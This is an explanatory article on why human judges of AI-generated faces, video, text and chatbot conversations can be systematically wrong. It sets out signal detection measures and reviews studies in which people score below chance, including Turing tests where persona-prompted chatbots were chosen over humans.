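# When human judges are systematically wrong rather than merely noisy

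## What is the difference between a noisy judge and a systematically wrong one?

AI developers rely on people for many judgments, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, whether a photograph shows a real person, or whether a summary matches its source document. A person who makes these judgments is a judge, and a model that makes them is a model judge.

Noise is error that varies from judge to judge, or from one occasion to the next, so it averages out over many judgments. Collecting more judgments, the usual remedy for unreliable judgment, therefore reduces noise. It does not reduce systematic error, which goes in the same direction across judges or occasions.

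In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book on human judgment, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare the two kinds of error to shots at a target. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots scatter around it. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, a viewer can still see which teams scatter their shots but can't tell a tight cluster in the right place from one in the wrong place. The same problem arises when people judge AI output. If ten judges agree, a researcher learns that there is little noise. To learn whether they are right, the researcher needs ground truth, the correct answer established independently of those judges.

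### Why repetition removes only one kind of error

On the website Thought Economics, Kahneman gives the example of a person who measures a line several times with a very fine ruler. The readings differ a little, and that variation is noise. If the ruler had lost its first two millimetres, every reading would also be off by the same two millimetres, and taking more readings would not reveal the error.

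The algebra is short. Let the true value be t, and let the judge's answer on one occasion be t + b + e. The term b is the judge's constant lean. The term e changes from occasion to occasion, averages zero and has variance σ². The squared error on one occasion is (b + e)², or b² + 2be + e². Over many occasions the middle term averages zero, because e does, which leaves:

mean squared error = b² + σ²

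Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman called this equation trivial but extremely important because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. He suspected that in many situations noise does more damage than bias.

Averaging n answers from the same judge reduces the variance to σ²/n if the occasional errors are independent, but it leaves the squared bias unchanged. Suppose a judge marks essays 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the scatter) of 20 points. One mark has a mean squared error of 100 + 400 = 500. The average of four marks for the same essay has 100 + 100 = 200, and the average of a hundred has 104. More marks can't bring the error below 100, because that is the squared bias. In practice, averaging helps less than this, because a person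 who remembers yesterday's mark does not give an independent one today.

Variation affects yes-or-no answers differently. It adds error on items where the judge's usual answer is right and reduces error on items where the usual answer is wrong. Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* shows this for learning algorithms trained on different data sets, but the reasoning carries over to a person who answers on different days. For example, a judge who calls a particular fake "real" seven times out of ten is wrong 70% of the time. If the same judge gave that usual answer every time, the error would rise to 100%.

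The word "bias" can be confusing because it has three uses. In the equation it means average error. Kahneman pointed out to Nesterak that psychologists also use it for the mental mechanism that produces such errors. "Response bias" means a habit of favouring one answer, and it needs separate treatment because it can make a judge look better or worse than they are.

### Sensitivity and response bias

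Chance level is the accuracy of someone who guesses at random, which is 50% with two equally frequent answers and 25% with four options. Comparing a raw percentage with chance can mislead, because the percentage reflects both ability and any preference for one answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw this one" every time. The score is 100% whether the participant has an excellent memory or remembers nothing and tends to say yes. Only a test that also includes new faces can separate the two. Similarly, a study that shows people only AI-generated images cannot measure how well they detect them.

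Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s from older work on perception, models this simply. Each item gives the judge an impression of some strength, such as how artificial a face looks. Impressions vary, so some real faces look artificial and some fakes look natural. The judge sets a threshold, called the criterion, and says "fake" whenever the impression exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of fakes the judge calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items the judge calls fake.

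Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from fakes and the average impression from real items, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot separate the two kinds of item. A negative d′ means that the judge has them reversed. Response bias has its own measure, c, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

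c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

When correctly answering "fake" counts as a hit, a positive c means the judge leans towards answering "real".

The encyclopedia's comparison of two participants shows why the separation matters. One recognises 84% of old faces but also calls 16% of new ones old. The other recognises 98% of old faces but calls 50% of new ones old. Averaged over old and new faces, the first is 84% correct and the second 74%. Yet both have a d′ of about 2, which means their memories are equally good and the second participant scores lower only because they say "old" more readily.

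### Two judges who each catch 31% of fakes

The same confusion does more harm below chance. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that a group of untrained people recognised 31% of the fakes. Two hypothetical judges could each match that rate in a test that is half fake and half real, and differ only in how they treat the real items.

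| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake | 31% | 31% |
| Real items called fake | 40% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.24 | +0.18 |
| Response bias (c) | +0.37 | +0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy | 45.5% | 53% |
| Expected score on pairs | 43% | 55% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on fakes and on real items. A University of Birmingham handout gives an equivalent formula, 0.5 plus half the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

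The headline "people spot only 31% of fakes" is accurate for both judges but misleading about one of them. The second judge can tell fakes from real items slightly, but misses most fakes because of a habit of saying "real". The first judge has a milder form of that habit, but it cannot explain the result. Reluctance to say "fake" lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but it does not push the hit rate below the false-alarm rate. That happens only if fakes look less artificial than real items do.

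If both judges dropped the habit and set a neutral criterion, then under the model the second would catch about 54% of fakes and wrongly accuse 46% of real items, while the first would catch 45% and wrongly accuse 55%. Advice to be more suspicious therefore helps the second judge find more fakes with a tolerable rate of false accusations, but the first would still be wrong more often than right.

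A slightly negative d′ from a single yes-or-no test suggests that a judge is systematically wrong, but that conclusion needs support from a second kind of test. The formula for d′ assumes that impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread for fakes as for real items, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that a yes-or-no test cannot check these assumptions. If fakes look much more alike than real items do, a strict judge with a little sensitivity can still have a hit rate below the false-alarm rate, and so a negative d′.

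### Why a choice between two is easier to read

In a two-alternative forced choice, the judge sees one fake and one real item side by side and must say which is which. The judge only has to pick the item that looks more artificial, without deciding how artificial an item must look to be called fake. A general reluctance to say "fake" therefore doesn't affect the answers, and percent correct becomes a fair measure of sensitivity.

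In the same model, the judge compares two independent impressions, and the difference between them has a spread √2 times that of one impression. The expected share of correct choices is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. This gives the two judges the scores of 43% and 55% in the table, one below 50% and one above, although both scored 31% on the yes-or-no test. When Gray and colleagues showed pairs of faces to new groups of untrained people, they scored 42%, which a habit of saying "real" alone cannot explain.

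Showing items in pairs does not remove every habit from a judge's answers. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* describes position bias, a preference for the item on one side. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* reports that answers can also depend on the trials just before, as when people avoid the position that was correct last time. But if the experimenter places the fake left or right at random, a judge who always picks the left is correct half the time, so habits like these move a score towards 50% but not below it.

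### What a score far below chance reveals

Complete ignorance can explain a score at chance but not one far below it, because a person with no information could not avoid the right answer so consistently.

Clinical psychologists use below-chance scores to catch people who feign an impairment. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The examinee must choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, guessing if necessary. Someone with real memory loss scores around 50%, while someone who remembers and avoids the right answers scores lower. In a teaching exercise from WISE, a site for statistics students, a man claims to be deaf. He reports a tone half the time when none sounds, as a guesser would, but only 10% of the time when one does. His d′ is −1.28, which means he can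 hear the tones.

As in the analogy, people fooled by a convincing fake perceive a difference between the two kinds of item but attach it to the wrong answer, although they aren't hiding anything. Someone who knew this could raise a score of 30% to 70% by reversing their choices, whereas reversing a score of 50% gains nothing. Knowing to reverse them requires ground truth for at least a sample of similar items.

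A researcher has to rule out luck before interpreting a low score. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values of d′ to sampling error or to people mixing up the response buttons, and this is often the sensible explanation when the test is small. About one in fifteen people who guess on 100 pairs will get 42 or fewer right. On 1,000 pairs, a score of 42% is five standard deviations below the average for guessing.

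Scores at chance are also ambiguous. Orthey and colleagues report that nearly half of people who feign an impairment deliberately mix right and wrong answers, so they score near 50% and go undetected by the standard test. A judge of AI output can score 50% unintentionally, by being right on 80% of one half of the items and 20% of the other.

### Below chance on what?

"People do worse than chance" can mean that they do so overall, on one class of item, or on certain items. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others.

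Scoring below chance on one class is the weakest evidence of systematic error. Both judges in the table score below chance on fakes, but a judge who answered "real" to everything would score 0% on fakes and 100% on real items. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a judge's ability from accuracy on fakes without also knowing accuracy on real items.

A judge can also be below chance on certain items while doing well overall. Someone who is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of a test and 15% of the time on the rest scores 75%, which hides the items on which they are reliably wrong. But researchers who look for such items after the fact will always find some. If five people guess on 1,000 two-way questions, all five will miss the same 31 or so by chance. Showing that a judge is reliably wrong on certain items therefore requires fresh answers to those items, or a reason to expect trouble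 with them in advance.

A judge is below chance overall if they are less accurate than guessing across both classes together. Even this depends on the mix of real and fake items. If 80% of the items are fake, the second judge's accuracy falls to about 40%, although their sensitivity is still positive. Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix, and a forced choice between one real and one fake item avoids the problem.

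### Terms for confidence, training and oversight

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence on a set of items is right on 80% of them. When there are two options, a judge who scores below chance on a set of items cannot be well calibrated on them, because a judge who thought an answer had a 40% chance of being right would choose the other one.

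Aggregation combines several judgments into one, for example by majority vote. Judges have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same items.

Preference learning means training a model on people's choices between outputs. Developers often use those choices to fit a reward model, which predicts human preferences, and then use its scores to train another model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the broader practice of training a model to score highly on human ratings, or on a reward model fitted to them.

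A human baseline is the human performance on a test that a model's performance is compared with. Scalable oversight is a set of methods meant to let people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided, for example by having one model point out flaws in another's answer.

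## When do people judge AI-generated content worse than chance?

Only a few experiments have found that people do worse than guessing when real and generated items are scored together. The clearest cases involve computer-generated faces and short text conversations in which a chatbot plays a human character. In most other studies, people score at chance or somewhat above it. Many of those studies report scores below 50% on some of the fakes, but usually because people are reluctant to answer "fake", not because the fakes seem more real to them than the real items.

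### Faces that look more real than photographs

Gray and colleagues used faces from StyleGAN3, an image generator released in 2021. They recruited 283 "super-recognisers", who score far above average on tests of face recognition, and 381 controls of ordinary ability. Some controls came from Prolific, a site that pays research participants, and others from a university laboratory's volunteer list.

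The researchers chose 80 generated faces and 80 photographs with the same mix of apparent gender and ethnicity, and left out faces partly hidden by hats, glasses or hands. In the single-face test, participants had ten seconds to label each face "real" or "not real". In the paired test, new participants saw one generated face beside one photograph and were asked to pick the generated one. The researchers then repeated both tests with new groups who had received a few minutes of training.

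| Group | Fakes called fake | Sensitivity (d′), single faces | Response bias (c), single faces | Correct on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific controls, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | +0.34 | 42% |
| Volunteer controls, untrained | 30% | −0.47 | +0.38 | 42% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | +0.02 | +0.32 | 54% |
| Prolific controls, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | +0.74 | −0.02 | 64% |

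The three untrained groups were biased towards answering "real" to about the same degree, so this bias does not explain why the controls did worse than the super-recognisers. The controls also called real photographs fake more often than they did generated faces. The Prolific controls' average d′ and c imply that they called about 46% of the photographs and 30% of the generated faces fake.

Four separate groups of untrained controls, 242 people in all, scored significantly below chance, two on single faces and two on pairs. Carelessness would only have moved their scores towards 50%, and the researchers had excluded people who failed attention checks. The volunteers took longer over each face than the Prolific group but did no better.

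These are group averages. Scores on pairs had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points among the Prolific controls, so some individuals scored above 50%. The untrained super-recognisers did not differ significantly from chance on either test, so their exceptional skill with faces protected them from the reversal but did not enable them to spot the fakes.

### What a few minutes of training changed

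The training took about five minutes. Participants saw six generated faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, judged ten practice faces with feedback, and then saw the flawed examples again.

Trained controls caught 51% of fakes on the single-face test, compared with 31% without training. With training, the bias towards answering "real" disappeared. Under the signal detection model, this change alone would account for roughly three-fifths of the gain, but it would also add about as many false accusations of real faces. The rest of the gain came from sensitivity, which rose from −0.49 to about zero.

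On pairs, where suspicion doesn't affect accuracy, training raised the controls' accuracy from 42% to 48%, which is from below chance to about chance. The super-recognisers improved by about as much, but they started at chance and so ended clearly above it.

The benefit varied by face. When the Prolific controls judged pairs, training raised their accuracy by more than ten points for 30 of the 80 generated faces and lowered it for 28, although some of this variation is luck because only about 60 people judged each face. Gray and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted, and they expect such training to help less as generators leave fewer visible flaws.

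### Chatbots that judges pick over real people

The largest departure from chance comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to appear human, and then decides which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 of these tests with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 Prolific participants. The judge chatted with both at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. As with the paired faces, the judge had to choose one of the two, so response bias does not explain the scores.

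The researchers gave some models a "persona" prompt to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They gave others a plainer prompt, telling them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine | Prompt | Time limit | Judges who correctly picked the human |
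|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Plain | 5 minutes | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 5 minutes | 64% |
| ELIZA | None | 5 minutes | 77% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 5 minutes | 79% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 44% |
| ELIZA | None | 15 minutes | 83% |

Judges who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona mistook it for the human 73% of the time. Students were right in 31% of these games and Prolific participants in 24%. Each judge met this version at most once, so the 254 verdicts don't come from a few gullible people. A result this far from 50% is also not luck. The judges could do the task when the machine was less convincing, since they correctly identified the human in 77% of games against ELIZA.

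The result depended heavily on the prompt. With the plain prompt, judges correctly picked the human over the same model 64% of the time. With the LLaMa persona, Prolific judges scored below chance, at 35%, while students scored 55%, which did not differ significantly from guessing.

Jones and Bergen picked the two models and the persona after trying seven models and five prompts in an exploratory study. They then tested their choices in new games, so the 73% wasn't just the luckiest result from many attempts. But it describes a best case for the machine, not the rate at which people mistake chatbots for humans in general.

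The score also depends on the human participants, who had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that these participants might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a 19-year-old who uses slang. A judge in this test can go wrong because the machine fits the judge's idea of a person or because the real person doesn't fit it.

The researchers repeated the test with a 15-minute limit, 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they gave the persona to GPT-5. Judges were right in 41% of the games with GPT-5, which was only just significantly below chance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.05). They were right in 44% of the games with LLaMa, which was not significantly below chance. The longer test is good evidence that judges still could not pick out the human, but weaker evidence that they were reliably wrong. It also cannot show whether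 the extra time or the change of model raised the score from 27% to 41%.

Earlier versions of the test had the judge talk to one partner at a time, and their results are easy to misread. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, so they were right about it in only 46% of conversations. But they took real people for humans significantly more often, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. In a much larger game of this type (*Who are you?*, 2026), more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

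### Low scores on fakes alone

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) asked 87 people to distinguish 18 real video clips from 18 AI-generated ones, all without sound. Six of the generated clips came from each of three techniques: text-to-video, which creates a clip from a written description; image-to-video, which animates a still picture; and outpainting, which extends real footage beyond its original frame.

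Viewers correctly identified 79% of the image-to-video clips, 49% of the outpainted clips, 43% of the text-to-video clips and 64% of the real footage. Because half of the clips were real, overall accuracy was 60%, comfortably above chance, even though accuracy on text-to-video clips was below chance.

Viewers called 43% of the text-to-video clips and 36% of the real clips AI-generated, so the 43% is not evidence that they had the two reversed. On a test with equal numbers of each, they would have scored about 54%.

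Sarfraz and colleagues' figures suggest that viewers leaned slightly towards judging clips real. Viewers called 57% of the generated clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated, or about 47% of all answers, when the true share was half. The paper concludes the opposite, that viewers leaned towards suspecting AI.

Viewers may have mistaken real nature clips for AI-generated ones more often than they recognised text-to-video nature clips as AI-generated. They called 52% of the real nature clips AI-generated, while they recognised an average of about 37% of the text-to-video clips in the nature and historical themes. But each theme had only two text-to-video clips, so the peculiarities of a single clip could produce this gap.

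Four other studies report enough to compare answers on generated and real items:

- Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, asked 20 reviewers to label clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies as real, generated or uncertain.
- Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 people the kind of photograph that supports a claim in a civil dispute, such as a damaged car or spoiled food, mixed with generated counterparts.
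- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran an online game in which 165 people sorted pictures of men and women.
- *As Good as a Coin Toss* reports a survey of 1,276 people who sorted images, audio and video in a format modelled on a social media feed.

The table shows results for the hardest type of generated item if a study reports types separately, and for all generated items otherwise. The d′ values are approximate because they come from percentages pooled across people.

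| Study and generated items | Generated items called generated | Real items called generated | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, clips from Seedance 2.0 | 41% | 23% | +0.51 |
| Tan and colleagues, images from Gemini 3 Pro Image | 49% | 36% | +0.33 |
| Pavão, all generated images | 52% | 44% | +0.19 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, text-to-video clips | 43% | 36% | +0.18 |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss*, all synthetic items | 39% | 35% | +0.09 |

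Every sensitivity value in the table is positive. People in the survey correctly identified 39% of generated items, the lowest rate in the table, and the rate for Seedance 2.0 clips was just two points higher. But the reviewers who watched those clips had the highest sensitivity because they rarely called real footage synthetic. People in the survey called real items synthetic almost as often as generated ones, so their overall accuracy was 51.2%.

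People retained some ability to detect images from Gemini 3 Pro Image and Flux-2-Max, the two hardest generators in Tan and colleagues' study. They called 48.5% and 51.0% of these images synthetic, compared with 36% of authentic photographs. Tan and colleagues describe detection of these images as indistinguishable from chance because both rates are close to half, but the relevant comparison is with the rate for authentic photographs.

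Accuracy on real items can fall below 50% for the same reason. In Tan and colleagues' study, people wrongly rejected 51% of authentic receipts and lists and correctly rejected 71% of generated ones, so they were suspicious of documents in general but could still tell the two kinds apart.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* reports 46.6% accuracy on images of human faces, real and synthetic together, compared with 54.7% on landscapes. This could be a milder version of the reversal that Gray and colleagues found, but a habit of saying "real" could also produce it if most of the faces were synthetic. At the survey's overall accuracy rates, a set with 70% synthetic faces would give almost the same score.

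### Items that most people get wrong

Showing that people are reliably wrong about particular items takes fresh answers to those items, which Liang and colleagues collected.

Three reviewers judged each of about 16,000 generated clips, and all three called 1,080 of them real. Two more reviewers judged these 1,080 without knowing where they came from, and both called 633 of them (59%) real. Reviewers called generated clips real 34% of the time overall, so if all the clips had been equally convincing, two reviewers would both have called a clip real about 12% of the time. Even if every clip had been as convincing as the average clip from Seedance 2.0, the most convincing generator, the figure would have been 27%.

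Luck in the first round therefore cannot explain the result. The 633 clips make up about 4% of the generated clips, and a disproportionate share of them, half, came from two generators, Kling and Seedance 2.0. This group is not visible in the overall accuracy on generated clips, which was 60%.

Evidence from a single round is weaker. Pavão reports that accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Each of the 120 images received about 39 answers, so even if everyone had guessed, there would have been roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one image scored as low as 26%. The 87% score is too far from 50% to be luck, so the images did differ in difficulty, but the 26% score alone does not prove that people would get that image wrong again.

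### How common are results below chance?

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to identify generated text, images or voices. Of the studies' 34 estimates of accuracy, eight were significantly above 50%, one was significantly below, and 25 were compatible with guessing.

The one low estimate comes from a study in which 565 people classified social media accounts as bots or humans. Its text describes their performance as essentially at chance, so they probably scored only slightly below it.

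Ramos's table contains some lower figures, but they cover only generated items, so they do not establish that people mistake generated items for human work and human work for generated items. English instructors recognised 28% of machine translations into Arabic, and adults in another study recognised 29% of images from the generator FLUX.1-dev. In a third study, accuracy on AI-generated faces was below chance.

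At the other extreme, two poetry critics both identified an AI-generated poem, and two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme identified 97% and 99% of AI-generated personal statements. Voices were the easiest to identify overall. All three estimates were significantly above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

The count of one in 34 probably understates how often people fall below chance. Ramos calculated the margins of error as if each participant had given a single answer, although most gave many, which makes the margins wide. Gray and colleagues' 65 Prolific controls scored 42% on pairs. Ramos's method would give that score a range of about 31% to 54%, so the review would have counted it as compatible with guessing. The review includes neither that study nor Jones and Bergen's. It also covers only one database, where Ramos screened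 the 1,200 most relevant of more than 22,000 records.

The evidence is fairly clear that people rarely score below chance across a whole test. Two of the best-documented cases each involve one kind of content, and the chatbot result also depends on a particular prompt. Low accuracy on just the AI-generated items or just the human-made ones is common, but it often doesn't mean that people have the two reversed. Nobody has measured how common reliably misleading items are across different kinds of content, because few studies collect a second round of answers.

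### How the choice of items changes the score

An accuracy figure depends on which generated items the researchers include. Tan and colleagues used six image generators that were current at the time, and detection ranged from 93% for Qwen-Image-Plus to 48.5% for Gemini 3 Pro Image. Average detection across all six was about 65%. Without the two generators whose images were easiest to detect, it would have been about 54%, with the same participants and kinds of scene.

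Some researchers also pick the most convincing outputs by hand. Pavão ran each prompt several times in the image generator Midjourney and kept the most realistic results, and the designers in Sarfraz and colleagues' study kept the best of several clips for each condition. Tan and colleagues instead kept the first valid image for each prompt. Overall accuracy was 65% in their study and 54% in Pavão's. The two studies also differ in subject and generator, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

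Whether hand-picked images are appropriate depends on the use. Pavão points out that people who post generated pictures online usually choose the best ones, so hand-picked images are a fair test of what the public sees. Someone who reviews all of a model's output would see a more ordinary mix. Pavão's result shows that hand-picking is not enough to push people below chance. It may not be necessary either, since Gray and colleagues selected their faces for pose, demographic balance and an unobstructed view, and do not report selecting them for realism.

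Newer generators are often harder to detect, but a generator's age alone is a poor predictor of how well people will detect its output. Gray and colleagues attribute their participants' low scores partly to StyleGAN3, because people had done better in studies of its predecessor, StyleGAN2. But StyleGAN3 was four years old when their paper appeared, and it misled people more than the much newer generators in Tan and colleagues' study did with photographs of objects. People also don't always score below chance on generated faces. In one of the studies that Ramos reviewed, 250 adults scored 61% on them.

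Finally, most experiments tell participants to look for generated content, which people rarely expect to do in daily life, so laboratory scores may be higher than people would achieve without a warning. In one study in Ramos's review, participants who knew that their conversation partner might be an AI system were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. Only 21 people took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

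## Why do different people make the same mistake?

People who have never met can make the same mistake because they rely on the same cues. A cue is any feature that a judge takes as evidence, such as a typing error or a familiar-looking face. If people share a cue that has nothing to do with the right answer, they agree with each other more than guessers would but still score about 50%. They score below 50% only if the cue is reversed, meaning that the feature they associate with real items is more common in generated ones.

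### Generated faces that look more typical than real ones

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) named the reversal on faces and tried to explain it. They showed 124 White US residents 100 White faces each, half photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2, and asked whether each face was human. Participants judged 66% of the generated faces human but only 51% of the photographs, which gave an average d′ of −0.49. Four of the five faces they most often judged human were generated, and four of the five they most often judged artificial were real people.

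To find out which cues had misled the first group, the researchers asked 610 other people to each rate the same faces on one of 14 attributes, without telling them that any of the faces were generated. For each attribute, they measured how generated faces differed from real ones and how the ratings related to the first group's judgments, then compared the two.

Generated faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the photographs, and people mistakenly took all three qualities as signs of a real person. Generated faces also looked more attractive and symmetrical, and people correctly took those qualities as signs of artificiality. But the misread cues had a combined effect of −0.67 on a standardised scale, against +0.37 for the cues people read correctly.

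A machine-learning model that received only the 14 average ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly. The two kinds of face therefore differed in ways that people could see, but the judges took some of those differences as evidence for the wrong kind.

Miller and colleagues base their explanation on face-space theory, which treats faces as points in a space with the average face at the centre. Faces near the centre look familiar because they resemble many others. The researchers argue that a generator reproduces the most common features of its training photographs, so its faces cluster near the centre and look familiar, which leads viewers to mistake them for real ones.

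About 69% of the faces used to train the image generator StyleGAN2 were White, so people should mistake its faces for real ones most often when the faces are White. Miller and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment with 315 participants. Participants judged 70% of generated White faces human, compared with 52% of White photographs. For other faces, both figures were about 51%.

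### Is averageness the cause?

The evidence that people misread cues is stronger than the evidence that averageness is the reason. In Miller and colleagues' analysis, generated faces looked more average, but averageness did not independently predict whether people judged a face human. Proportions had by far the largest effect, about four times that of familiarity. Roughly half of the overall reversal remained after the researchers accounted for all 14 attributes. The analysis is also correlational, since nobody altered a face's proportions to see whether judgments changed.

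In *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, Ivory and Nightingale (2026) measured averageness by locating 478 landmarks on each of 1,200 faces and calculating how far each face was from the average real face of the same gender and ethnic group. Generated faces were about half a standard deviation closer to the average than real faces were. But within each type of face, averageness did not significantly predict how often people classified a face correctly.

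Averageness may still have a small effect, because accuracy on StyleGAN2 faces fell slightly as averageness rose in all eight groups. For White faces, accuracy fell by about three percentage points per standard deviation. At that rate, the half-deviation difference would explain only one or two points of the 15-point gap that Miller and colleagues found.

Geometry leaves out skin and lighting, so faces might still mislead people by looking average. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people on faces from Adobe Firefly, which uses a different method called diffusion. Participants rated the real faces as slightly more average than the generated ones and classified 65% of faces correctly. That fits the averageness account, but they had studied labelled examples first, which may have helped them. Averageness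 can also help people judge correctly, since people with exceptional face recognition in *Too good to be true* tended to judge the most average faces artificial.

Other results fit the account less well. Participants in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* remembered generated faces better than real ones, although Miller and colleagues' raters had found generated faces less memorable. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to create fictional people to match photographs drawn equally from four ethnic groups. Their 110 participants were right 43% of the time, with a d′ of −0.50, so the reversal is not confined to StyleGAN or to sets of White faces. Neither Ivory and colleagues' experiment nor *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found a similar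 reversal for voices.

### Shared ideas about how people write

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), the shared cues mostly led to scores at chance. In six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether AI had written self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, freelance-work and holiday-rental sites. Participants in the three main experiments were right 50% to 52% of the time. Scores stayed below 52% even when participants were paid for accuracy or given immediate feedback.

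Yet readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07. If readers call half of the profiles AI-generated, this means that two of them agree on about 53.5% of profiles instead of 50%. Their accuracy was too close to chance for this agreement to have come from knowing the right answers. Jakesch and colleagues inferred that people shared flawed rules of thumb, and compared the features that predicted readers' judgments with those that predicted which profiles were actually AI-generated.

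| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to indicate | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical errors | AI | Human |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | Human |
| First-person pronouns | Human | Neither |
| Family topics | Human | Neither |

A simple rule labeled a profile AI-generated if at least a third of a separate group of raters had found it nonsensical or repetitive, and it was right 59% of the time. Readers lost this advantage by also relying on cues that were irrelevant or pointed the wrong way. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) likewise reports that the features people used to identify AI teammates were only weakly related to who was human.

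Judges can also score at chance overall while relying on a cue that usually misleads them. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish with 36 participants and ChatGPT 5.2. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 wrong and three undecided. Judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each question. In 23 of these rounds they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. They did better when they looked for signs of a personal self or relied on what they knew about language models.

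In earlier experiments, people pretended to belong to a social group other than their own, and language was the most reliable way to expose them. Segersven and Henttonen attribute the reversal to outdated beliefs about what AI can write. The instructions may also have contributed by leading the model to write more casually than the human participants. Its prompt told it to write like a Finn aged 18 to 35 and to use everyday expressions, while the people who registered for the study were 37 on average and received only minimal instructions.

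The English-language Turing tests described earlier provide the best experimental evidence that style matters. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), an earlier version of Jones and Bergen's paper, reports that judges cited linguistic style, conversational flow and personality much more often than knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4.5 fooled judges far more often with the slang-using persona than with the plain prompt, but the persona changed other things besides slang, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any single cue.

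Whether a rule of thumb misleads people depends on the text. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) asked people whether a doctor or ChatGPT had written replies to health questions. Participants correctly judged 67% of the replies on back pain and 47% of those on diabetes, and the diabetes result is compatible with guessing. When explaining their judgments of the AI-generated replies, 29 people mentioned emotion in the diabetes advice and only one mentioned it for back pain. People who expect warmth from a human will do worse when the AI reply is warm. But each participant judged only three replies, so the gap could reflect the choice of questions.

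*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024) found that readers guessed "human" more often for AI-generated poems than for poems by human poets. The paper suggests that readers found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of human poems for machine incoherence, though this explanation is more tentative than the finding itself.

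These mistakes are common but not universal. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes experienced users who detect AI-generated text accurately. They treat flawless grammar as a sign of AI, while some readers in Jakesch and colleagues' study treated grammatical errors as a sign of AI.

### Cues that used to work

Early generated faces often had distorted teeth or glasses that merged into the skin. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) cites researchers who say that many people still rely on such flaws, although newer generators make far fewer of them.

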